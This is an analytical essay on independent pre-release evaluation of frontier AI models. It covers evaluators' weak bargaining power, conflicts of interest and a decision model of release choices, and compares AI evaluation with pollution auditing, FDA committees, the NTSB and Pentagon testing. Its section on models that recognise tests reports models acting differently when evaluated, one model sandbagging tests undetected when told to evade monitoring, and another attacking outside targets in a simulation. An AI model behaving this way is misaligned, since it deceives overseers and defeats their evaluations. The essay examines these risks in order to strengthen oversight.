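Evaluators have little power to demand more time or access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. An older METR post, *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, lists companies' willingness to give METR access among the factors that would determine its future as an auditor. An evaluator that refuses a four-day test may get no test at all, and the developer can still release the model.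 Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. In August 2026, Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra AI* reported that the length of US federal reviews and the access they would involve remained unresolved.

### AISI's loss of early access in September 2026

An evaluator can also lose access because of a dispute between governments. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra early, but Claude Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model whose pre-release evaluations excluded AISI, according to ITPro. In a letter about both models to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute was in daily contact with companies, including Anthropic, and had long-standing arrangements to test their models. AISI said in a statement that it continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, but did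 not say which new models it could test.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same day. According to Politico's unnamed sources, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director requested that AISI wait until American authorities had tested the models. An unnamed senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The Financial Times had earlier cited British officials who saw the Mythos decision as part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had replied to ITPro when it published its article.

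The official's claim seems at odds with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks before, though AISI may have received that model after the Americans had finished with it. If the press accounts of the request and the 17-day wait are right, AISI could advise on the September models only once customers were using them.

Losing AISI matters even though it is one of many testers. It had just caught Astra attacking outside targets in a simulation, while OpenAI's own test, which gave the model a similar opportunity, had found nothing. An American agency may be equally skilled but might not think of the same test.

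### Who runs the tests and who pays for them

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Outsiders therefore conducted about 166, or just over two per card. This number doesn't measure quality, because a quick set of questions and a month of expert red teaming each count as one evaluation.

The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The rest of the funding comes largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than chance would explain. If several evaluators depend on the same funder, a change in its priorities could hurt them all. They may also share its view of which risks deserve attention, in which case a second evaluator would add less independent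 evidence than it seems to.

The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, and it doesn't show that any evaluator softened a finding to please a funder. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and accepts no money for other tests. It discloses the arrangement in its public reports and never accepts payment that depends on the results. Developers can ask it to redact confidential business information but can't remove findings for being unfavourable.

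SecureBio also has work from a regulator, as part of a consortium that will spend three years helping the European Commission assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. Public contracts like this make an evaluator less dependent on developers' money, though it still needs developers to give it access to their unreleased models.

METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and subsidised computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs "required skills and potential bias".

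Some ties between evaluators and AI companies are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety and then on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, pointed out that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also evaluate models. Their involvement would make the field less dependent on a few organisations, but they too would need a company's permission to test a model before release.

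### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. NPR describes this as the first embedded partnership of its kind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has expressed interest in a similar arrangement.

Embedding evaluators inside the company could solve much of the problem with late advice. They could examine snapshots of the model throughout training, question the engineers and raise objections long before anyone has set a launch date. They could also see whether the company had already found a fault, which outsiders usually can't.

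Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting its AI tools to other companies. An evaluator from Accenture who recommends delaying a new Claude model might therefore hurt another part of Accenture's business. Accenture may keep the two teams apart, but neither company mentioned the potential conflict in its press release. Accenture referred NPR to those press releases, and Anthropic did not respond.

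Accenture's conflict of interest is more direct than METR's. METR has a reason to stay on good terms with developers in general, whereas Accenture benefits commercially when customers adopt the products of the company it evaluates. Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting the embedded team publish its recommendations without approval, or by choosing a firm with no sales relationship.

### Models that recognise tests

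More time and better access won't help much if the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

A favourable result can be much less reassuring if some deceptive models recognise the test, even though the evaluator reports the same result. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model will deceive its users, and that a test catches 90% of deceptive models and never fails an honest one. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to about 2%. If half of the deceptive models recognise the test and behave well, however, the test catches only 45% of them, and a model that passes still has about a 12% chance of being deceptive.

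Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, as may have happened in AISI's simulated attacks with Astra.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits its measurements of how often Astra reasons about being graded or monitored. It found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and, when instructed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit a model's alignment that don't depend on reading its reasoning. This is another argument for giving outside evaluators access to activations, though no one has shown that activations reliably reveal whether a model is faking its behaviour.

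A model that recognises a test and tries to score well may not be hiding a larger plan. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. But Mallen also said it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test. A developer can act with some confidence on a demonstrated jailbreak, because it works whether or not the model suspects a test. Advice that a model is safe to release because it behaved well deserves much less weight.

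## Theory and experiments on when advice changes decisions

A developer may believe an evaluator's warning and still release the system, because the developer would bear only a small part of any harm. A simple decision model, with numbers invented for illustration, can show when this happens.

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and an evaluator flags 80% of flawed systems and 20% of sound ones. Out of 100 such systems, the evaluator will flag 8 of the 10 flawed ones and 18 of the 90 sound ones. A warning therefore raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 8/26, or about 31%. A clean result lowers it to 2/74, or about 2.7%.

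Let the developer's benefit from a release be 1, and let *L* be the loss that the developer itself would suffer from a flaw, for example through lawsuits, penalties and lost customers. If *p* is the chance of a flaw, a release is worth this much to the developer:

1 − *pL*

Holding the system back is worth nothing, so the developer releases whenever *L* is below 1/*p*.

| Developer's own loss (*L*) | Without advice | After a warning | After a clean result |
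|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.25 | Releases | Releases | Releases |
| 3.25 to 10 | Releases | Holds back | Releases |
| 10 to 37 | Holds back | Holds back | Releases |
| Above 37 | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |

Advice changes the decision only if the developer's own loss is between 3.25 and 37. Within that range, advice stops a release if the loss is below 10. If the loss is above 10, the developer would hold back without advice, so advice changes the decision by permitting a release. A developer in this position badly wants a clean result and has a motive to pressure the evaluator.

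### How liability can make the same advice matter

Suppose that a flaw would cause a loss of 20 for society but only 2 for the developer. The developer will release all 100 systems, including the 10 flawed ones. If liability raises the developer's loss to 5, it will hold back the 26 systems that the evaluator flagged, even though the evaluator's reports are the same as before. The developer then releases only two flawed systems, but it also holds back 18 sound ones. The developer's benefit minus society's losses rises from −100 to +34.

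Too much liability makes advice useless again. If the developer's loss is above 37, it won't release even a system with a clean result.

A developer's willingness to be tested also depends on whether it loses more by releasing a flawed system after a warning than without one. Suppose it loses 2 if it releases a flawed system without a warning and 5 if it does so despite one. It will then obey warnings but prefer not to be tested, because releasing without a test is worth 0.80 to it on average and testing first reduces this to 0.70. If it loses 5 either way, testing raises the average from 0.50 to 0.64. When testing is voluntary, a rule that adds a penalty only for ignored warnings may therefore lead companies to avoid evaluators.

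### Cheap fixes and weak tests

Evaluators often report problems that a developer can fix without giving up the release. If a fix costs 0.1 and completely removes the flaw, both limits fall by 90%, to 0.325 and 3.7. A developer with a loss of 2 would ignore advice to hold the system back, but would make the fix after a warning and skip it after a clean result. This fits the 2025 cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic fixed weaknesses that government testers had found, and neither company reported a delay.

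A weaker test changes fewer developers' decisions. If the evaluator catches only 40% of flawed systems, perhaps because some models detect the test, a warning raises the chance of a flaw to 18% and a clean result lowers it to 7.7%. The advice then affects only developers whose loss is between 5.5 and 13.

The model assumes that the evaluator is honest and that the developer knows how accurate it is. A 1982 model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel drops the first assumption. In it, an adviser knows more than the decision-maker but wants a different outcome. The further apart their interests are, the less the decision-maker uses the advice, and both end up worse off. Crawford and Sobel assume that the decision-maker knows exactly what the adviser wants, which readers of an evaluation report usually don't.

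### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when outside auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit each year. The auditor visits the plant three times, measures its pollution, recommends ways to control it, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

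The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

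- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, initially 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

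Towards the end of the trial, the researchers also back-checked some plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but in the back-checks, 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore can't have come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

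Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because of cleaner waste water. This difference is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

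The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the regulator's penalties probably explain why. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. As in the decision model, better information changed behaviour mainly where the recipient had a lot to lose.

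The trial is strong evidence that assessors report more honestly when the assessed company doesn't control their income and someone checks their work. However, Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The auditors' reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

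AI evaluators face a related problem even when they take no fee, because they need companies to give them access. Random assignment would help, since a developer could no longer choose a lenient evaluator. A second team could also back-check an evaluator's work by repeating a sample of its tests on the same model snapshot. The result would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where everyone measured the same pollutants with the same equipment. Two competent AI evaluators may get different results because one of them wrote better prompts.

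There is no public evidence that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did. An evaluator that depends on the developer seems more likely to choose an easy test or soften its conclusion, and a back-check that repeats the easy test won't detect either problem.

The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI, because the auditors reported to a regulator that could shut down a plant, while AI evaluators mostly report to the company itself. More honest reports may change little if nothing happens to a company that ignores them.

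### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest

*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes two experiments in which disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest left the recipients of advice worse off. The same could happen if evaluators disclosed their ties to developers and let readers decide how far to trust them, although disclosure would be much easier than reforming the market for evaluations, which would take years.

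Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore ran the first experiment with 147 students and six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, then guessed how much money was in it. They earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely and then gave the estimators a written suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this incentive.

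| Average over six jars (true average value $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict of interest. The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because guesses that were far too high offset others that were far too low. One flaw in the experiment was that people tended to underestimate the jars, so exaggerated advice sometimes brought an estimator closer to the truth.

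A second experiment, with 261 people, corrected for this by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, about which participants had much better information. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, so advisers could build a reputation, and advisers had to write the disclosure by hand. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested prices about $31,000 above their own private estimates. With disclosure, the gap grew to about $52,000. Estimators discounted the advice by about $14,000 more with disclosure, but this was too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 a round.

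Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) published the coin experiment under the dissertation's title and offered two explanations for its result. Advisers who expect the listener to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading somebody who has been warned. The three researchers examined both mechanisms in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

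Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. Real conflicts usually produce subtler bias, which the adviser may not notice. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the argument seems right for AI evaluations, where nobody expects an evaluator to lie outright.

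Competition among advisers may protect clients better than disclosure does. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had to worry about their reputations. It concludes that mandatory disclosure can make bias worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This is reassuring only if clients want accurate advice, and the auditors in Gujarat competed for clients who wanted to look clean.

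The advisers' behaviour in these experiments is a poor guide to how AI evaluators behave. The students earned money directly by misleading an anonymous stranger, whereas METR and AISI have public reputations and get no bonus for reassuring anyone. The estimators' difficulty is more relevant, because someone who reads that an evaluator depends on a developer for access knows that the report may be too favourable but cannot tell by how much.

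### Whether disclaimers reduce reliance

Experiments on warnings and disclaimers suggest that people can understand them and still be influenced.

Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some were told that the suggestion was random, and others that it came from somebody who wanted them to answer too high or too low. A fourth group got a vague warning, modelled on those companies use, that the source "may have been trying" to influence them. Students who saw high suggestions gave much higher answers than those who saw low ones, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. The study was small and, when Cain described it in the dissertation, unpublished. It also had no group without a warning, so it can't show that warnings in general do nothing.

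Cain also cites an experiment with mock jurors deciding damages. The median award was $15 million when the plaintiff's lawyer suggested between $15 million and $50 million, and $50 million when the lawyer suggested between $50 million and $150 million. The judge had told all the jurors that lawyers' recommendations were not evidence.

The closest evidence on written disclaimers comes from company announcements. American companies often publish forecasts with a warning that actual results may differ. In the first of two experiments in *Disclaiming the Future*, non-professional investors seemed to understand from such a disclaimer that the forecasts might be unreliable. But there was little evidence that the disclaimer changed how much the forecasts influenced their valuations of the company.

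The second experiment examined how investors reacted after losing money. The disclaimer made them feel less wronged and less entitled to compensation, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2018). Asay and Hales, who ran both experiments, report that investors still felt more wronged when the evidence suggested that managers had knowingly misled them. According to Governance Intelligence's *Report raises concerns over legal disclaimers*, the disclaimer weakened the desire for compensation even among those investors, and made no difference to the others.

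So the disclaimer did little to protect investors beforehand, and it made them less inclined to blame the company afterwards. If the same is true of AI evaluations, a hospital that reads "these results are preliminary" may buy the model just as readily and later feel less entitled to complain, whatever its legal rights are.

Disclaimers on AI evaluations may work somewhat better. A hospital or bank can employ specialists, who may be harder to sway than non-professional investors, and a specific caveat gives them something to check. Asay and Hales suggest that investors might protect themselves by thinking of reasons management's plans could fail. An evaluator could help its readers do the same by listing the most likely ways its conclusion might be wrong.

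### How far people discount advice

Developers may have the opposite problem from the public and pay too little attention to outsiders. Psychologists usually study this with a simple exercise. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise the first one. The "weight of advice" is how far the participant moves:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

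A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. If the participant and adviser are equally well informed and make independent errors, a weight of 0.5 is usually best, because averaging cancels some of the errors. Across experiments with more than 17,000 participants, the average weight was only 0.39. It rose to 0.48 when participants believed the adviser was especially good.

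In the decision model, suppose that a developer initially puts the chance of a flaw at 10% and should raise it to 31% after a warning, but moves only 39% of the way, to about 18%. It will then release unless its own loss is above 5.5, whereas the threshold would be 3.25 if it fully accepted the warning. If it discounts a clean result in the same way, advice changes its decision only if its loss is between 5.5 and 14. This range is almost the same as for a developer that fully trusts an evaluator who catches half as many flaws. Persuading developers to take findings seriously may therefore help as much as a large improvement in the tests.

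Yaniv et al. (2012) report that people who already have an opinion give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether they receive two, four or eight of them. If developers behave similarly, a fourth outside report that confirms the first three will add little weight. Some of this discounting could be reasonable, since evaluators who use similar methods may make the same mistakes.

How much people already know is a likely explanation for why they trust biased advisers too much and honest ones too little. Estimators who had barely seen the jar had little else to go on, so even advice they distrusted affected them. People who have already formed an opinion tend to stick to it because they know their own reasons better than the adviser's. Developers have their own tests, staff and opinions, while the public and most customers have little except the published report. I therefore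 expect developers to give outside advice too little weight and everyone else to give it too much.

### What could carry over to release decisions

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether outside advice changes decisions about releasing frontier AI systems. Existing experiments on advice involve students, small investors and textile plants, and most of the laboratory ones had only a few dollars at stake. A release decision involves many people, months of internal evidence and possibly billions of dollars. Groups may correct an individual's mistakes, but Cain cites research in which groups behaved more selfishly towards outsiders than individuals did.

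The research on discounting advice probably applies best to findings that call for judgement, and less well to jailbreaks that engineers can reproduce. When Apollo advised against deploying the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had to decide how much weight to give an outside evaluator's interpretation. Anthropic's objections to Apollo's prompts may have been sound criticism, ordinary discounting or some of both, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

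A trial with AI companies would be difficult because there are only a few frontier developers, whereas the Gujarat trial had 473 plants. Researchers could randomise findings instead of companies. For example, evaluators could send half of their serious findings in the usual way, and the other half with a specific recommendation and a request for a written reply within 30 days. Independent testers, without knowing which half each finding was in, would later check whether the faults remained.

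If 14% of the ordinary findings led to a fix and the new procedure raised this to 30%, a trial with about 200 findings, slightly more than the 179 serious findings in the Belfer Center's study, would have a good chance of detecting the difference. A real trial would need more, because a company's responses to findings aren't independent, and staff who got used to replying to some findings might start treating all of them more carefully.

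## How often advice is followed in medicine, transport, defence and policing

No one has yet run such a trial with AI companies, so the best records of how organisations treat non-binding advice come from other sectors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports on whether a new weapon works before the military buys it in bulk. In England, West Midlands Police takes its data and AI projects to an ethics committee.

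None of these advisers can stop the activity they advise on. In other respects their positions differ a lot, both from each other and from that of an outside AI evaluator:

| Adviser | Who receives the advice | Must the recipient reply? | Is the advice public? | Who can block the activity? | How often does the recipient follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA committees | The FDA | It must record the reasons for its decision | Yes, in open meetings | The FDA | 78% to 88% of votes |
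| NTSB | Regulators, companies and others | The Transportation Secretary must, within 90 days | Yes, and so are official replies | Regulators | About 80%, as judged by the NTSB |
| Pentagon test director | The Defense Secretary and Congress | No | Partly, since much of it is classified | The Defense Secretary, or Congress through the budget | No published rate |
| Police ethics committee | The Chief Constable and an elected commissioner | The committee expects a reply but cannot enforce one | Mostly | The Chief Constable or the commissioner | No systematic record |
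| AI evaluators | The developer | No | Sometimes | Usually only the developer | Documented response to 14% of serious findings |

The percentages measure different things, so the last column is not a ranking.

### Votes of FDA committees

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) compared the votes at 376 committee meetings between 2008 and 2015 with what the FDA then did. The agency went against its advisers 22% of the time. According to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019), it was more restrictive than they had recommended in 62 cases, for instance by refusing a drug they supported, and less restrictive in 21.

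The FDA departed from 23% of its advisory committees' favourable recommendations and 19% of their unfavourable ones, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), so it was almost as willing to overrule a warning as an endorsement. It looks much more cautious than its advisers in these figures mostly because committees vote yes far more often than no.

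The FDA was least likely to follow advice about products already on sale. At 27 of the meetings, the committee voted on a safety action, such as a new warning on the label or a withdrawal from the market. After a year, the FDA had not taken the action the committee wanted in 12 of these cases (44%). It overruled advice against a new product or a new use in only nine cases, out of 349 meetings on such approvals.

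Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, looked only at prescription drugs, but over a longer period. They found 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021 and could compare 298 votes with a later FDA action. The two agreed in 262 cases, or 88%. For new drugs, the result depends heavily on when one checks:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA had acted accordingly after one year | FDA had acted accordingly by November 2022 |
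|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes that committees replaced with a second vote on the same drug.

A year after the vote, the FDA had followed advice against a drug about as often as advice in favour. But it kept approving drugs from both groups, so its agreement with positive votes rose and its agreement with negative votes fell. Among drugs that it eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. A negative vote thus often delayed approval by almost two years rather than preventing it. That is a large effect, and even a much shorter delay would matter in AI, where developers replace their models within months.

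An approval several years after a negative vote doesn't necessarily contradict the advice, because the company may have completed another trial in the meantime. However, the FDA seldom asked its advisers about the new evidence. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, interprets this as a way for the agency to avoid scrutiny before a controversial reversal. Daval and his colleagues did not test the FDA's motives, and the agency may also have held few meetings because they take time and money.

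On safety actions, Daval and colleagues found that the FDA agreed with its advisers in 23 of 26 cases, a much higher rate than in the earlier study. They gave the agency more than a year to act and left out medical devices. More than half of their safety votes also asked whether a drug's label was appropriate, and changing a label is easier than taking a drug off the market.

### When the agency stops asking

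The FDA decides which drugs go to a committee, and the number of committee meetings on drugs fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier study that found committees reviewed over half of newly approved drugs in 2010 but only 6% in 2021.

This makes the agreement rate hard to interpret. Suppose the FDA would overrule its advisers on 20 drugs out of 100. If it anticipates 15 of those disagreements and skips the meetings for those drugs, it will overrule its advisers on only 5 of the remaining 85. Its agreement rate rises from 80% to 94%, even though it seeks advice on fewer drugs.

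In 2025 the FDA held seven advisory committee meetings and went against the advice in three cases, or 43%, compared with 16% between 2020 and 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. With only seven votes, the 95% confidence interval for the 2025 rate runs from about 10% to 82%, so the increase may be due to chance.

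The fall in meetings is better evidence of a change in attitude. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering ending meetings on specific drugs because he thought them redundant and laborious. He later seemed to retreat from this, and he resigned in November. The next meeting on a drug was in April 2026, nine months after the previous one. McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that the committee voted 6 to 3 against one AstraZeneca cancer treatment and 7 to 1 in favour of another.

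### Aducanumab

The FDA's best-known decision to overrule its advisers was its approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped its two late-stage trials in March 2019, after an independent monitoring committee concluded that they were unlikely to succeed. In June, FDA staff and Biogen formed a working group to re-examine the data. Over the next year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce.

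One of the trials had a favourable result and the other contradicted it. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain.

The FDA and Biogen jointly wrote the briefing document that the committee used to prepare for the vote. FDA staff drafted one paragraph and then asked Biogen to move it into the company's own section. Some FDA statisticians had doubts about the drug, and the congressional investigators found that the document did not adequately represent this disagreement. The advisers still voted against the drug, which suggests that a one-sided briefing doesn't always produce the result its writers want.

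In April 2021 an internal council of FDA experts also gave unfavourable feedback on ordinary approval. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen it would consider accelerated approval instead. Under this procedure, the FDA can approve a drug because it changes a biological marker in a way that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab reduced amyloid plaque in the brain, and the FDA approved it on 7 June.

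Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, explained the decision to the committee's chair the same day in a memo, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021). He acknowledged that the committee had not directly discussed accelerated approval. The FDA had accepted its advisers' answer and then approved the drug on a ground it had never asked them about. Similarly, if an evaluator reports that a filter doesn't work, an AI developer could accept the finding and release the model anyway, arguing that it isn't dangerous enough to need the filter.

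The advice may still have had some effect, since accelerated approval required Biogen to run a further study to confirm that patients benefited. But senior FDA officials told the investigators that the agency changed course only after the internal council's meeting, so the outside committee's advice was at most part of the reason.

Three members of the committee resigned, as Medical Xpress' *Three FDA advisers quit over agency approval of aduhelm* (2021) reported. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, said the agency owed the nation "a detailed justification", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Harvard expert quits FDA panel as Biogen drug furor grows*. He is also one of Daval's co-authors, which is relevant to their criticism of the FDA, though their counts come from public records that anyone can check.

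Aducanumab then failed commercially. Medicare, the federal insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for it outside clinical trials, according to Fox Business' *FDA approval of Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm 'rife with irregularities,' House report says*. Biogen had expected more than 85% of its target patients to have Medicare. The company withdrew the drug from the market in 2024, citing financial concerns, according to an update to Gutis (2020), *Aducanumab Setback?*.

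The committee's vote may have influenced Medicare, though it could also have read the trial results itself. Joseph Ross, one of the researchers behind the 2019 study, told MedCity News, about another disputed drug, that if the evidence isn't strong enough for the committee, "you have to wonder if it's strong enough for the payers". Even when the main decision-maker disregards public advice, that advice can reach others who are free to refuse the product. A confidential report to an AI developer can't reach customers or insurers in this way.

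### Accident recommendations in transport

The US National Transportation Safety Board has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations* (2026), but cannot force anyone to carry them out. Federal law requires the Transportation Secretary, whose department includes the regulators of aviation and railways, to reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the department receives. The reply must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and must give reasons for any refusal. Companies and local authorities are not required to reply, although many do.

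The NTSB then judges the response. It keeps a recommendation open while the recipient is working on it or disputing it, and closes it as acceptable or unacceptable once it expects no further action. For example, it investigated a crash that killed all ten people on board after part of the flight controls came apart and the aircraft fell into the water. It sent recommendations to the manufacturer and the regulators in 2023. In April 2026 it closed three of them after deciding that the manufacturer had dealt with the problem, according to its *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*.

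The share of NTSB recommendations with an acceptable outcome stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% in every year from 1988 to 2008, according to the agency's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009). Annual results would normally vary more than this, so the figures are probably cumulative, and one bad year would barely change them. In 2025 alone, the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of 88%.

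This kind of acceptance rate excludes recommendations that are still open. If the NTSB issues 100 recommendations and after five years has closed 40 as acceptable and 10 as unacceptable, the rate is 80%, even though recipients have carried out only 40 of the 100. A fix that took ten years also counts in full, as does an alternative measure that the NTSB considers good enough. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses an even looser description. In a fact sheet that the aviation journalist Dan Pimentel reported on, it claims that the two agencies "agree on a course of action about 80 percent of the time", but they can agree on an action without anyone having completed it.

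The share of recommendations followed also varies widely between recipients. Journalists found that the federal railway regulator had acted on 5 of 81 NTSB recommendations, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). The regulator is part of the department that must answer every recommendation within 90 days, so a duty to reply evidently doesn't guarantee action, even when the adviser is famous and people have died.

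The response to a collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, shows how much the response to advice depends on its type. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that March about the design of the airspace around Reagan National Airport, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB. When it completed its investigation in January 2026, the NTSB made 50 recommendations, nearly three dozen of them to the FAA. By May the FAA claimed to have fully addressed seven and planned to finish more than half by the end of 2027, but The Air Current found its replies on some of the others vague. In July, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) insisted in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that all 50 were necessary.

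AI developers seem to make a similar distinction between specific fixes and broader advice. But aviation regulators act after a disaster that everyone has seen, whereas AI evaluators usually warn about harm that hasn't happened yet.

### Weapons tests before full-rate production

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. In an operational test, ordinary troops use a weapon in conditions as close to combat as possible. The Director must approve the plan for each test before it begins and has a legal right to the data, two powers that AI evaluators generally lack.

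The Pentagon buys major weapons in two stages. In the first, called low-rate initial production, it orders a limited number, partly to have something to test. It can't move to full-rate production until the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Suitability includes how often the weapon breaks down and how easily crews can repair it. The Defense Secretary can add comments to the report but must send Congress the Director's text unchanged.

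The Pentagon must by law obtain the advice of its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but it does not have to follow it. In the annual report for 2023, for example, the Director's office found that the F-35 fighter's reliability, and the share of the fleet that was ready to fly, still fell short of what the services expected. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. By then the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had already delivered almost 1,000 aircraft as low-rate production, so the formal approval made very little practical difference.

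This case shows how a decision-maker can satisfy a rule about testing before a decision while making most of the decision earlier. AI developers could do the same by giving a model to a growing number of selected partners before the official release. The case doesn't prove that the Pentagon was wrong or that it ignored a recommendation. The Director reports findings and doesn't tell the department whether to buy. An aircraft that spends too much time under repair may still be the best one available, and cancelling it would have left the United States and its allies with older fighters.

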